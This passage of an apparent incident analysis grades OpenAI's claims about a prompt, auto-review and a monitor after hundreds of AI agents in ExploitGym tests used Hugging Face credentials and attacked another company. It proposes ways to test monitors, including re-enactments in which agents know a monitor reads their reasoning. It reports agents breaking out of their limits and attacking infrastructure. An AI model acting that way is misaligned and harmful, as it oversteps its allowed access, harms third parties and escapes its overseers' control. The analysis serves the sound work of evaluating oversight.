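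It is harder to show that anyone should have expected hundreds of agents to attack another company. The agents' use of Hugging Face credentials in May was in the records, but OpenAI does not say that anybody noticed it then. In accident investigators' terms, the data were available but perhaps not observable. One of the outside investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident "absolutely wild" and described what had been surprising about it. Surprise after the fact is evidence, though weak, that the whole course of events was not obvious beforehand.

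A blinded review could help. Security specialists who do not recognise the case could read a file of what OpenAI's responders knew on 7 July, mixed in with files on other tests, and say whether they would have let the tests resume.

OpenAI's monitoring claim could also hurt the company in such a dispute. If a monitor that OpenAI already used elsewhere would have given a day's warning, the decision not to run it on these tests looks worse. Baron and Hershey found that people judge a decision more harshly when they learn that a rejected option would have turned out better. But the claim is not evidence of what OpenAI had reason to believe about the monitor's value before July.

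### Grades for the three claims

On the proposed scale of evidence, which runs from 0 to 5, all three claims get a grade of 2 at most for now.

| Claim | Grade | What would raise it |
|---|---|---|
| The production prompt cuts attacks on infrastructure over 100-fold | 2, provisionally | The models tested, the number of runs with and without the prompt, and tests with a message board and with other agents urging an attack |
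| Auto-review would have flagged most dangerous actions | 2 | The version and its date, how OpenAI chose the runs, the false-alarm rate, and re-enactments in which auto-review blocks actions and agents can try again |
| The monitor would have paged staff more than a day before the breach | 2 | The version and its date, the time of the first severe alert, the false-alarm rate, and tests of how staff respond |

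The claim about the production prompt is hard to grade on this scale. OpenAI compared runs with and without the control, as grade 4 requires, but has not reported testing it against adaptive attacks. Grade 2 is a cautious choice until OpenAI publishes the numbers.

The evidence for the monitoring claim supports the sentence "The revised monitor flags the recorded activity." If OpenAI confirms that it did not tune the deployed monitor on the incident, it can drop the word "revised", but the claim would still need a false-alarm rate to reach grade 3.

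OpenAI could probably reach grade 3 with records it already has. In early July, before it knew about the intrusion, it was running a monitor on its coding agents. It could run that exact version on all the ExploitGym transcripts from 7 to 11 July, including those from agents that never found the message board, and on a random sample of other research work, then report when the first severe alert appeared and how many false alerts the monitor raised. If the old version misses the attack and the current one catches it, that would show how much of the result depends on hindsight.

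The current version should be tested on incidents that did not shape it. Anthropic's four incidents would be useful, because they involved different models and different tests. The companies would have to share transcripts that contain sensitive details, perhaps through an outside evaluator. OpenAI's engineers have probably read Anthropic's public accounts, so these incidents may also have influenced the current version.

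Grade 4 would require re-enactments in a sealed copy of the research environment. Testers would run the agents with and without the monitor, have the usual staff answer the pages alongside their normal work, and let the staff choose between pausing the test and repairing one route. In some runs, the agents would know that a monitor reads their reasoning. The main research model would be the best one to use, but OpenAI has restricted access to it for good reason. GPT-5.6 Sol is available, but it made up about 5 percent of the attackers, and its results may not apply to the model that made up the rest.

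Grade 5 requires measuring the monitor's effect in later use, which will be difficult because OpenAI is also changing its network, training and response rules. It would help to introduce the monitor to some workloads a few weeks before similar ones, so that OpenAI could compare how often agents in each group break out of their limits. The counts would have to come from a source other than the monitor, such as network logs, because workloads without the monitor would otherwise appear to have no escapes.
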